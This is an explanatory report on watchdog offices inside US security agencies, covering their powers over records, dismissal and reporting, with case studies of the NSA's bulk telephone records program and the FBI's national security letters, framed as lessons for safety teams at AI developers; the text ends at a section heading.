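# Internal watchdog offices in security agencies, their power over surveillance and analytics programs, and what it suggests for safety teams at AI developers

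## What watchdog offices inside security agencies are and what powers they hold

Security agencies such as the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Department of Homeland Security have watchdog offices that audit their programs, review the programs' effects on rights and privacy, hear complaints and report what they find. These offices do not run operations. Most are part of the agency they check, while a few are elsewhere in the government. They are small compared with the agencies. In 2014 the civil rights office at Homeland Security, one of the larger ones, had 104 staff and a budget of a little over $20 million. Companies that develop advanced AI have since set up safety teams that are likewise employed by the organization whose products they assess, so the record of the older offices is relevant to them too.

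The kinds of office differ in who can dismiss the head, which records the staff may see and whom they may report their findings to. Most of the examples are American. Several American offices lost staff, members or access to records in 2025 and 2026, so in some cases their formal powers are wider than the powers they exercise.

### Where the American offices came from

The modern inspector general dates back to a fraud against the Department of Agriculture. In 1962, the department's investigators found that a businessman, Billie Sol Estes, had used false statements to cheat its cotton allotment system, and that better coordination between its auditors and investigators would have exposed him much sooner. The Secretary of Agriculture responded by creating a single inspector general. *One Lantern in the Darkest Night* (Check and Radsan, 2010), a study of the CIA's inspector general, traces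 the idea from there to the Inspector General Act of 1978. Congress was eager for information about the executive branch after Watergate, and the act set up thirteen such offices.

In those years the CIA also watched Americans who protested against the Vietnam War, under a program called CHAOS. President Ford set up a three-member Intelligence Oversight Board in the White House. His commission on the CIA recommended a stronger inspector general there, but for more than a decade the agency's director went on choosing and removing the inspector general at will. The Iran-Contra affair, in which the CIA helped to supply Nicaraguan rebels despite a congressional ban, and a long quarrel afterward over whether Congress could read the inspector general's reports led Congress to create an independent post in 1989. In an anecdote that Check and Radsan retell from the earlier period, a CIA officer named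 Floyd Paseman told the inspector general in private that he suspected his station chief of taking government furniture. The inspector general and the chief were close friends, and Paseman's boss soon retaliated against him.

A second wave of offices came after September 11, 2001, often through the same laws that widened the government's powers. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 expanded surveillance and detention, but also required the Justice Department's inspector general to review complaints of civil rights abuse. The 2002 law that merged twenty-two agencies into Homeland Security gave the new department an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. An intelligence reform act of 2004 created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), and a 2007 act made it an independent agency and required civil liberties officers in the main security departments.

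Shirin Sinnar's *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015) describes this as a trade in which the oversight provisions helped win support for the new powers. The wording of the mandates fits her account. Congress told PCLOB to ensure that the need for counterterrorism measures "is balanced with the need to protect privacy and civil liberties", which is a weaker duty than defending them.

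### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency, has a legal right to its records, and reports to both its head and the legislature. In the large departments, the President appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent, and the U.S. Code requires the choice to be based on integrity and professional ability, without regard to party. Only the agency head or deputy may supervise the inspector general, and generally neither may block an audit, investigation or subpoena.

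Inspectors general have little protection against dismissal. The President needs no particular cause to dismiss one, but must send a written explanation to both houses of Congress thirty days in advance. Since December 2022 the explanation has had to include "detailed and case-specific reasons". The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the same notice rule covers inspectors general appointed by agency heads at some smaller agencies. At best, the rule delays a dismissal and draws attention to it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without following the rule.

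The right to records is much stronger. Under the U.S. Code, an inspector general has timely access to all records and other materials available to the agency that relate to the programs under review, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". An agency therefore cannot refuse by citing a general secrecy or privacy statute. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies and private individuals, though not from federal agencies, and federal courts will enforce those subpoenas. If an inspector general's own agency unreasonably refuses a request, the inspector general must report the refusal to the agency's head, who may well be responsible for it, and can then turn to Congress.

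Two exceptions limit the right of access. Congress can pass a law that expressly mentions the inspector general and expressly restricts what the inspector general may see; a law that does only one of these has no effect on access. (Grand jury material has its own procedure, in which the Attorney General decides within fifteen days, though the Justice Department's inspector general does not need that permission.)

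The other exception concerns national security and applies at particular agencies. At Homeland Security, the U.S. Code places the inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" whenever an inquiry requires sensitive information about intelligence, counterterrorism, open criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources and a few similar matters. The Secretary may then bar the inspector general from seeing the information, issuing a subpoena, or carrying out or completing the inquiry. The Secretary must first determine that the ban is necessary to prevent disclosure, preserve national security or avoid significant harm to U.S. interests.

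The Secretary must report each use of this power to the inspector general in writing within seven days and give reasons. The inspector general then has thirty days to send Congress a copy of the notice, with a statement agreeing or disagreeing with the decision. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General has a matching power over the Justice Department's inspector general. It also requires written reasons and a copy to Congress, but has no seven-day deadline. At the CIA, as Check and Radsan described the law in 2010, the director had to report a blocked inquiry to the intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general could add comments.

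An agency head can thus lawfully end an inquiry, but only with written notice that reaches Congress. That notice is required only when the head formally invokes the power, so Congress learns of an informal refusal only if the inspector general complains. In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work* (2026), a letter to the leaders of three congressional committees, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari wrote that he had never received such a notice from any Secretary, although units of the department were refusing him records at the time.

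None of this lets an inspector general stop a program. Inspectors general have no operational control over the agency, and they must persuade its managers to act on what they find.

### Civil liberties, privacy and compliance offices

A civil liberties or privacy office is a unit inside an agency that advises its leaders on rights or personal data and reviews how its programs affect those rights or data. The U.S. Code requires the heads of ten departments and agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, to designate at least one senior officer as principal adviser on privacy and civil liberties. The officer reports directly to the agency head, and the statute does not protect the officer from removal.

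The agency head must ensure that the officer learns of proposed policy changes, that decision makers consult the officer, and that the officer has access to whatever material and personnel the officer considers necessary. But the duty rests on the head, and an officer who meets resistance has no subpoena power and cannot go to court. The officer also has no authority to halt agency activities. At least once a year, the officer reports to Congress, the agency head and PCLOB on the advice given and the response to it. Congress originally required these reports quarterly, then reduced them to twice a year in 2014 and once a year in 2022.

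Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties follows this pattern, except that the President appoints its head without Senate confirmation. Sinnar found that the office's testimony to Congress went through the department's clearance process, which in some circumstances included the White House, and that its reports also needed internal clearance. Other offices could therefore object to a criticism before any outsider read it.

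A compliance office has the narrower job of checking whether staff follow existing rules, not whether those rules are good. The FBI and the NSA modeled theirs on corporate compliance programs. The FBI created its office after an inspector general's audit exposed serious problems with national security letters, which are demands for records that the bureau issues without a judge. The NSA overhauled its own after a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that supervises some surveillance, ordered the government to show that it had fixed its failures to obey earlier orders. The agency appoints the head of its compliance office, and management largely decides what the staff can see and do. Some compliance offices have no duty to report to Congress.

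### The oversight board and the data protection officer

PCLOB reviews counterterrorism programs across the whole executive branch. It has a full-time chair and four other members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent for six-year terms. No more than three members may belong to the same party, and three make a quorum. The U.S. Code has no provision on removing members. That gap mattered in January 2025, when President Trump removed three members and left the board without a quorum.

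PCLOB may see all relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and may interview officials. Congress excluded information about covert action from this access in 2015. If the board wants documents from a private company, a majority of members must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. The Attorney General may refuse, but must explain the refusal in writing and notify the judiciary committees of both houses. The board reports to Congress and the President at least twice a year and publishes as much as secrecy rules allow. It has no veto, but its reports must list any proposal that the government carried out against its advice.

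EU law requires each EU agency to have a data protection officer, who independently monitors how the agency handles personal data. Under the EU's 2018 data protection regulation for its own institutions, the agency appoints the officer for three to five years and can dismiss the officer early only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the outside regulator for those institutions. None of the American officials described above has comparable protection, although the officer's post ranks lower than theirs. The agency may not tell the officer how to do the job, and it must provide access to personal data and to the operations that use it. The officer reports to top management and cannot order a halt to those operations, but can consult the Supervisor, which can order one.

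### How an office without command authority gets results

Sinnar sorts the American offices into two types, internal advisers and external reviewers. Internal advisers give advice while decisions are being made, often before a policy exists, and answer mainly to executive officials. External reviewers are more independent, examine programs that are already running, and can speak to Congress and the public. Civil liberties offices lean towards the adviser type, while inspectors general appointed by the President are reviewers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is structured as a reviewer but has a mandate to both advise and review. Sinnar treats the two types as ends of a scale and tentatively argues that reviewers are better placed to change policy.

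An office of any type matters to the extent that it has leverage, meaning that it can get a program changed, delayed, disclosed or ended when the program's managers would not have done so themselves. Offices most often exert leverage by giving advice. An officer in the working group that drafts a policy can change it with little effort, though outsiders will rarely be able to tell, and the managers can ignore the advice.

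An office has more influence when it must sign off on documents. Many federal systems need a privacy impact assessment, which describes what personal data the system uses and how the agency handles the risks. If the privacy office must sign the assessment, it can refuse until the project makes changes. Schlanger (2014) studied offices of this kind after running the one at Homeland Security. *Offices of Goodness* lists clearance authority among their tools, alongside training, complaint investigations and reports to Congress, and concludes that their influence is always under threat and depends heavily on reinforcement from outside.

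Audit findings put pressure on agencies through deadlines and embarrassment. An inspector general must send recommendations to the agency head and to the congressional committees specified in the U.S. Code. The head has six months to decide what to do about an audit recommendation. If the agency has not finished acting within a year of the report, the inspector general must list the matter in each semiannual report until it has. Publication also lets the press and the courts see the findings, but classification restricts publication most for the most secret programs.

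An office can also appeal to a body that does have power over the agency, such as a legislature that controls its budget, a court that supervises its surveillance, or a regulator. Such appeals can fail too. *Protecting Rights from Within* (Sinnar, 2013), an earlier study of five inspector general reviews, found that the best of them uncovered legal violations that courts had never examined. Even these reviews mostly brought no remedy for victims and no consequences for senior officials, and it was up to politicians to carry out reforms.

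Four properties of an office affect how well these routes work. One is independence, which depends on who appoints and removes the office's head and who can edit its reports before outsiders see them.

An office that is free to criticize may still lack the money to investigate. The President's budget must show how much each inspector general requested alongside the amount the President proposes, and must include the inspector general's objection if the smaller sum would substantially inhibit the work. The head of Homeland Security's civil rights office had no comparable way to object. According to Schlanger, executive officials had to support the President's budget in public, even when Congress asked whether they needed more. PCLOB sought the right to submit its budget request without going through the White House, but failed to get it.

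Direct access lets a watchdog query an agency's systems itself, which goes further than a right to request documents. Without it, the watchdog receives extracts that the agency selects and has little means of telling what they omit.

The last property is stop power, the formal authority to block or suspend a program, a purchase or a release. The American statutes don't give this power to any of these offices. Agency heads have a version of it, which they can use to stop an inspector general's inquiry.

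## The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, 2001 to 2020

For more than a decade, the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. Its inspector general and its compliance office checked whether staff followed the program's rules. PCLOB publicly asked whether the program was lawful and whether it worked, but only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to the press in June 2013.

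### What the program collected and how analysts searched it

President George W. Bush authorized the collection in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. It was part of the President's Surveillance Program, a secret set of activities in which the NSA also intercepted some international calls and emails and gathered records of internet messages. No court had approved any of it. In December 2005 The New York Times revealed the interceptions, and the telephone companies grew uneasy about handing over records without a court order.

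The government therefore turned to Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records "relevant" to an investigation. A judge approved the telephone program in May 2006 with a ten-page order and no opinion explaining why the law allowed it. The court renewed the order about every ninety days and issued the first such opinion in August 2013, after the leak.

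The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest public description of the program. Each day the companies sent the NSA their new records, which listed each call's two numbers, date, time and duration. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States. The records did not include what the callers said or who they were, though the government could look up the owner of a number by other means. The NSA kept the records for five years.

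Under the rules, analysts could search the records only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number, and only after one of twenty-two designated NSA officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a listed terrorist group. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first "hop"), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third).

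If each number has 75 new contacts, two hops from a seed reach 5,625 numbers and three hops reach more than 420,000. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012. Late that year the court allowed it to run the searches automatically and keep the results in a separate "corporate store", which on the same assumption would hold records involving over 120 million numbers. Analysts could search this store using any number, without the suspicion required for a seed, as long as they had a valid intelligence purpose. The court's orders did not require a log of those searches.

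### What the inspector general could see

The NSA's inspector general, whom the agency itself appointed at the time, learned of the program in August 2002, about ten months after it began. EFF, a digital rights group, took the date from a leaked draft history by the NSA Office of the Inspector General. The office suggested that President Bush had not wanted to tell an acting inspector general about the program. But Joel Brenner became inspector general in April 2002 and, according to emptywheel's *Stellar Wind and the Intelligence Oversight Board Reports*, a critical blog post on the draft, still waited another four months to be told.

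The draft was the NSA's part of a joint review that Congress had ordered in 2008. The inspectors general of five agencies took part and released an unclassified version in July 2009. According to a notice from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019), the full version went to congressional committees and agency leaders in 2009, but all of it was secret, and the public saw part of it only after The New York Times sued.

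The inspector general's office struggled to learn the program's legal basis. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had written an opinion supporting the program. When the NSA's general counsel asked to read it, the White House refused, and the Vice President's counsel read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) quotes the inspector general's draft report on a second attempt, on December 8, 2003, when the inspector general and the NSA's deputy general counsel asked a Justice Department lawyer for the opinion. The Vice President's counsel showed up unexpectedly, refused, and told them that any request had to come from the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden. EFF notes that two years into the program, neither the inspector general nor the agency's two top lawyers had read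 the full opinion.

According to a passage of the draft reproduced in Daily Kos' *They don't need no stinking memos*, Hayden, the NSA's lawyers and the inspector general agreed that they could carry out the President's authorization without seeing the early legal opinions, although seeing them would have helped. Without the opinions, the inspector general could check whether NSA staff stayed within the authorization but could not judge whether it was lawful. A strong right to the agency's records would not have solved this, because the NSA did not have the opinions either.

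The one large change to the program in these years came from lawyers who had to approve it. The Attorney General or a designee had to certify each authorization "for form and legality" (Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). In 2003 the Office of Legal Counsel began to reexamine the program and came to doubt that parts of it were legal. After a long argument inside the administration, Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet records in March 2004. It resumed that July with the surveillance court's approval.

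The CIA's inspector general found that the agency, one of the program's customers, had no procedures for assessing how useful the program's output was and did not routinely note when it had contributed to an operation. The office therefore could not reach its own conclusion about the program's value. The reviewers also had gaps in their evidence, even though Congress had ordered the review. A former deputy secretary of defense declined an interview, and the White House had not answered the NSA inspector general's request for records of meetings by the time the review was finished.

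### The compliance failure of 2009

Under the court's orders, analysts could search the telephone records only with numbers that had passed the suspicion test. Several officials had sworn to the court that the program worked this way, but it did not. An NSA system called the alert list compared each day's incoming records with numbers that interested analysts and notified them of any match. In January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the test. The NSA had built the system under the President's program, before the court's rules existed, and had left it running.

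Justice Department officials discovered the problem that month, during an NSA briefing and follow-up exchanges, and reported it to the court. The NSA tried to fix the software, failed, and shut the alert list down. It told the court it had thought the restrictions covered only "archived data", which excluded records still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity".

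As a further explanation, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that no single person had understood the whole technical system. If that is right, a compliance officer who compared the written rules with the agency's own reports would have found nothing wrong, because the problem could be found only by examining what the software was doing.

Once people looked, they found that a second automated tool had also been searching the records without approved numbers, and that in April 2008 thirty-one analysts had searched the database over five days without realizing they were in it. After the NSA retrained them and changed the software, two analysts ran searches on 280 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion standard. In June 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had also put search results, including information about Americans, into a database open to other intelligence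 agencies. However, the NSA reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the program and identified none that came from a search on an unapproved number.

Walton could have ended the collection. In March 2009 he wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply, but he let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told him that it was vital to national security. He forbade analysts to search the records unless the court had approved each number in advance. He also ordered the NSA to report on a full review of its systems, the repairs it had made, its plans for oversight and the program's value. For six months the agency needed a judge's approval for its searches, which gave it a strong incentive to fix the problems. In September Walton let the agency approve numbers itself again, under more detailed rules.

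The NSA rebuilt its compliance office in response, and the court's later orders required the office and the agency's lawyers to make sure that everyone with access to the records received training. The office also had to monitor the software that limited searches and the logs of who had used the data. Justice Department lawyers met NSA officials at least once every ninety days and checked a sample of the reasons given for approving numbers. From late 2009 to late 2013 the government reported ten types of violation, most of them isolated. The more serious ones included nearly 3,000 files of records that the NSA had kept past the five-year limit and a large batch of customers' credit card numbers that a telephone company had sent by mistake.

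Rachel Brand, a member of PCLOB, later cited this history as proof that the existing oversight worked, since the government had reported the lapses itself and corrected them years before the leak. That is a fair description of how the government corrected the lapses, but it took much longer to detect them. The alert list had broken the rules every day since the court began supervising the program in 2006.

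### Lawful or wise

A program can follow every rule and still be a bad idea. Schlanger (2014), in *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap*, argued that the NSA's watchdog offices were almost all built to improve compliance with existing rules, and that almost nobody had the job of asking whether the rules should protect people better. She called this arrangement "intelligence legalism", a combination of rules with the status of law, some limited enforcement by courts, and a large role for lawyers. She wrote that it "gives systematically insufficient weight to individual liberty" (quoted in *Beyond Intelligence Legalism*, a 2015 post on the constitutional law blog Balkinization).

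Schlanger wrote in Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* that hundreds of people across the intelligence agencies spent all or most of their working days on compliance and oversight, so the agencies were not short of staff for this work. In Democracy Journal's *Infiltrate the NSA*, she proposed putting more people who care about civil liberties inside the agencies and giving them more power. The telephone program fits her diagnosis well, because after 2009 the NSA put great effort into searching the records properly, but its compliance staff had no mandate to ask whether it should have the records at all.

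One reply, also published by Just Security, is that Schlanger was too generous. On this view, the NSA broke the rules and used legal argument as cover for what it wanted to do anyway, rather than treating the rules as a moral code that demanded too little. The disagreement affects the remedy, because an agency that ignores its rules needs tougher enforcement before it needs better advice. The alert list gives some support to both sides. Walton plainly did not believe the NSA's reading of his orders, but PCLOB, which had access to the classified files, found no evidence of bad faith by any official in the program.

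Rascoff (2016) argued that the President, with the help of White House staff, is better placed than the existing oversight bodies to weigh the value of intelligence against the harm it does, including lost privacy, angry allies and damage to American companies. He had in mind the years after Snowden's leak, when allies and technology firms were putting pressure on the White House. Before the leak, however, two presidents had kept the telephone program going.

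President Obama created the position of civil liberties officer at the NSA in 2013, and the agency announced its first officer in January 2014, according to Sinnar. She describes the officer as an internal adviser, but the collection of telephone records had begun twelve years earlier, so the officer could not advise on it at the start.

### PCLOB's study of January 2014

PCLOB was barely working when the story broke. It had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman, David Medine, was sworn in days before the first article appeared. The other four members were part-time and could work no more than sixty days a year. In January 2014 the board had two permanent staff. Before the leak, the part-time members had picked a different surveillance law, the one that contains Section 702, as a priority. After the leak, thirteen senators, the House minority leader and President Obama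 asked PCLOB to look into the programs in the news.

The board had good access. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and read secret court opinions and inspector general reports. They also watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA, but they did not have direct access to run their own searches. The board reported that the agencies cooperated fully. It let intelligence officials check the facts in its draft section on effectiveness but did not show them its conclusions in advance.

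After the leak, officials listed fifty-four counterterrorism "success stories" for the NSA's programs, including twelve that involved the telephone records. For each of the twelve, PCLOB asked what the records contributed that investigators did not already have, and whether they could have obtained it with an ordinary request for one suspect's records. It sorted the answers into seven kinds of benefit, and some cases fell under more than one.

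| What the telephone records did | Cases, of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
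| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered that plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later produced a previously unknown number belonging to one of the plotters, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew who he was and how he was involved.

The single identification in the table is Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI about an indirect link between his phone and a Somali number it was tracking. The FBI then reopened a closed case, which led to four convictions. But Moalin had no part in planning an attack, and his number was already connected to other FBI investigations, so agents might well have found him anyway. PCLOB also doubted that finding the link required everybody's records,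 since the NSA had started from one known foreign number.

Officials also argued that the program could have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, who had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA knew the Yemeni number and that the government could have asked the telephone companies who was calling it.

The government chose the cases, presumably good ones, which makes the poor result more convincing. But a count of past successes cannot show whether the records would help in a future emergency, as Brand argued in her dissent.

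By three votes to two, PCLOB found that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. The majority gave four legal reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nobody could call the whole nation's records "relevant" to an investigation without emptying the word of meaning.
- The law covered records that a company already had, and did not allow a standing order to supply new ones every day.
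- It let the FBI obtain records, and the NSA is not the FBI.

The majority also found that the program violated a separate statute restricting what telephone companies may share with the government. It did not declare the program unconstitutional, though it expected the Supreme Court's older precedents on telephone records to become harder to defend.

Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Both considered the government's reading of Section 215 reasonable and pointed out that more than a dozen judges had accepted it. Brand thought the legal question belonged to the courts, and that telling intelligence staff they had been acting unlawfully for years was unfair and would make them timid. She weighed the small share of records anyone ever looked at against the value of having all of them at hand when a large plot emerged. Cook thought the board's measure of success was too narrow, because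 helping investigators set priorities or rule out a threat also has value. She also complained that the legal analysis had taken up the time of a tiny staff and delayed the Section 702 study.

Despite their split vote, all five members wanted the NSA to cut the number of hops from three to two, keep records for three years instead of five, require suspicion before searches of the corporate store, and send its suspicion findings to the court for review. The government could have made these changes at once, without a new law.

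### The USA FREEDOM Act and the program that replaced it

EFF noted that a year after the report, PCLOB's scorecard still listed its main recommendation as not implemented. Lawfare's *NSA's Section 215 Telephony Metadata Program Should and Can Be Shut Down* pointed out that the President could have stopped the collection himself without waiting for Congress.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize bulk collection. The section was due to expire at the start of June. Congress then passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which prohibited bulk collection and allowed the NSA to obtain call records only within two hops of a specific search term. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board now marks its first recommendation as implemented by that act.

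The leak clearly did more to bring this about than PCLOB or anything else. Without it, the senators would not have made their request, and the surveillance court had accepted the government's legal theory in secret since 2006. PCLOB was also not the first official body to recommend ending the program. A review group appointed by Obama concluded in December 2013 that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By the time PCLOB published its report, the President already seemed to want the records held outside the government, according to Brand.

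PCLOB's particular contribution was to test the program's value case by case, which only a body with security clearances could have done. Walton had let the program continue in 2009 on the government's word that it was vital, and no outsider could contradict that. After January 2014, anyone arguing in Congress or in court could cite an official finding that the records had made no concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation of a threat to the United States. The finding probably weakened the case for keeping the program, though the appeals court's ruling and the expiry date would have forced Congress to act anyway.

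The narrower program that followed was legal, in the judgment of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), but did little better. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the NSA had received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, counting duplicates. Collection still extended two hops from each target, so it reached many people. The 2018 records involved more than 19 million telephone numbers, although the NSA had only 11 targets that year, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*.

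Over about three years, the program cost more than $100 million and produced fifteen intelligence reports, two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), one report led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also described data errors that recurred despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them. The agency suspended the program in early 2019, about a year before the board published these figures, and Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020.

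## The FBI's national security letters and the inspector general's fight for records

While the NSA collected telephone records in bulk, the FBI demanded them through national security letters. Such a letter orders a telephone company, internet provider, bank or credit agency to hand over a customer's records, and no judge reviews it first. The FBI can use one to learn whom a person called or emailed and where their money went, but not to read the emails or listen to the calls.

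The FBI is part of the Justice Department, whose inspector general published reviews of the bureau's national security letters in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The reviews led the FBI to abandon one unlawful practice and set up a compliance office. From 2010, however, the inspector general had to fight for access to some of the bureau's records.

### How the 2001 law widened the letters' use

The first review, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), describes the rules before 2001. The records had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and only senior officials at headquarters could sign a letter. The USA PATRIOT Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. It also let the heads of all 56 field offices sign letters and gave the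 FBI a new power to obtain full credit reports in terrorism cases.

The new relevance standard made the biggest difference, because a record can be relevant to an investigation even if nobody suspects the person it describes. Agents could now request records about a suspect's contacts, and then about the contacts' contacts.

The FBI counted about 8,500 national security letter requests in 2000, 39,000 in 2003, 56,000 in 2004 and 47,000 in 2005. One letter can contain many requests, and the 2004 peak came from nine letters in a single investigation that requested information on 11,100 telephone numbers. The FBI kept the results indefinitely, whatever the outcome of the investigation, and copied many of them into a database that nearly 12,000 people could search.

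The rules required the agent to write a memorandum explaining why the records were relevant, and a supervisor, the field office's lawyer and a deputy to review it before the head of the office signed. But the lawyer worked for the head of the office and saw the first request only after supervisors had approved the investigation. When one of these lawyers asked twenty-two colleagues whether they would approve a particular request, some said they would, for reasons unrelated to its merits. The FBI's senior national security lawyers worried that some field office lawyers did not feel free to question their bosses' decisions.

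### What the 2007 review found

Congress ordered the review in March 2006, when it renewed the FBI's power to issue the letters. It asked how effective the letters were and whether the FBI had used them improperly or illegally. The inspector general's staff interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and examined over 31,000 documents. They also visited the field offices in Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco, four of the eight that made the most requests.

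In those offices they picked 77 case files and read up to five letters in each, 293 in all. They chose the files by judgment, not at random, so the error rates they found may not apply to the whole FBI.

Between 2003 and 2005, FBI staff across the country reported 26 possible violations involving the letters to the bureau's lawyers. In the 77 files it reviewed, DOJ OIG found another 22 that nobody had reported. FBI errors caused 12 of these, and companies caused the other 10 by sending records that the FBI had not asked for or had no right to receive. The FBI used two letters to demand full credit reports in a counterintelligence case, though the law allowed this only in terrorism cases. The office found no deliberate violations, but 60 percent of the files contained breaches of the FBI's internal rules on approving and documenting letters.

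The FBI had also given Congress wrong figures. The files contained 17 percent more letters, and 22 percent more requests, than the FBI's tracking database showed for the same cases. Late data entry alone kept almost 4,600 requests out of the reports to Congress. The inspector general estimated that the database lacked about 8,850 requests, or 6 percent of the total, but could not be sure because a malfunction had destroyed some of the data.

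The letters' effectiveness was harder to establish. Agents called them "indispensable" and "our bread and butter", and the FBI (2007) also used the word "indispensable" in its public response. But the bureau did not label information from the letters when including it in reports or passing it to prosecutors, so nobody could count how often the letters had contributed to a case. The review gives examples of success and the opinions of people who used the letters, which is weaker evidence than the case-by-case test that PCLOB later applied to the NSA's telephone program.

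### Exigent letters

The most serious discovery was a practice that bypassed national security letters altogether. In 2003 the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters began sending three telephone companies "exigent letters", which claimed that the FBI needed records immediately because of an emergency and had already sent subpoena requests to federal prosecutors. The unit had copied the wording from a letter that the New York office used while investigating the September 11 hijackers. Over the following year the FBI also signed contracts with the three companies to get records faster.

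Between March 2003 and December 2005, the FBI sent at least 739 of these letters, asking about some 3,000 telephone numbers. None of the signers had authority to sign a national security letter. Many of the letters did not concern an emergency, and some did not relate to any open investigation. The inspector general's staff drew 88 letters at random and checked the documents for the first 25. They could not confirm any case where someone had sent a subpoena request to prosecutors before the letter went out.

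Afterward the unit tried to get national security letters to cover records it already had. It asked field offices to open investigations for this purpose, sometimes without telling them it had the records. Some offices refused or ignored the requests, and others complained to the FBI's lawyers.

The lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, and one of them thought it broke the law. For nearly two years they advised the unit to keep exigent letters for real emergencies and to issue proper letters promptly afterward. They also offered staff to speed up the paperwork, but the unit never accepted. The lawyers had the knowledge they needed as internal advisers, but they should have insisted that the practice end instead of advising the unit on how to repair it.

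DOJ OIG's follow-up, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), found that employees of the three companies had been working inside the FBI, next to the people who wanted the companies' records. FBI staff also asked for records by email, telephone, in person and on informal notes. They had the companies' employees check what the records showed before anyone had made a formal request, a practice they called "sneak peeks".

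To issue an ordinary national security letter, an agent had to record the reason for the request and send it up a chain of command. DOJ OIG pointed out that agents skipped both steps when they used exigent letters, and that no supervisor or lawyer reviewed them. Senior officials said they had not known about exigent letters. Willie Hulon, who ran the Counterterrorism Division and later the National Security Branch, told DOJ OIG that he had "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process".

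The investigation also found abuses that the first review had missed. In three inquiries into leaks to the press, the FBI had improperly sought reporters' telephone records or other information about their calls. The bureau had also made inaccurate statements to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about how it obtained some records. In 2006, senior counterterrorism officials signed eleven improper "blanket" letters to cover records that the unit had already collected.

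### What the FBI changed

In response to the 2007 report, the FBI quickly agreed to every recommendation, banned exigent letters and began requiring staff to keep signed copies of national security letters. It later moved the telephone companies' employees out of its offices and reviewed the improperly obtained records to decide which to purge.

A new computer system, in use throughout the FBI from January 2008, produced each letter and its approval memorandum from the same data so that the two would match. By February 2008 the bureau's lawyers had trained more than 3,000 people. Director Robert Mueller and his deputy pressed field office heads to obey the rules, and the deputy asked about the letters when assessing their performance.

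The FBI also ran its own check, this time on a random tenth of its national security investigations from 2003 to 2006. It sent 170 inspectors to all 56 field offices for five days, and they reviewed 7,863 letters. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) reports that the FBI found possible violations at a rate of 9.43 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in the inspector general's earlier sample, so the first review had evidently not exaggerated the problem.

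Most of the 640 possible violations involved companies that had sent the FBI too much information. FBI staff failed to notice this in 553 of 557 such cases.

The FBI was plainly making an effort, but even its count of violations was probably too low. Many of the inspectors had no experience with national security letters, and they found only one violation across six field offices. When supervisors sent new teams to those offices, the teams found 83 more. The inspector general's staff then rechecked files at three offices that the FBI had declared free of violations and found another 15. FBI inspectors also could not find the records that companies had sent in response to 532 letters.

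The Justice Department added a check from outside the FBI. In April 2007, lawyers in its National Security Division began visiting field offices to read investigation files, including national security letters. Until then, they had mostly reviewed the bureau's use of court-approved surveillance. By the end of the year they had reviewed fourteen field offices and one headquarters division, and they found the same kinds of mistakes the inspector general had found.

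### The Office of Integrity and Compliance

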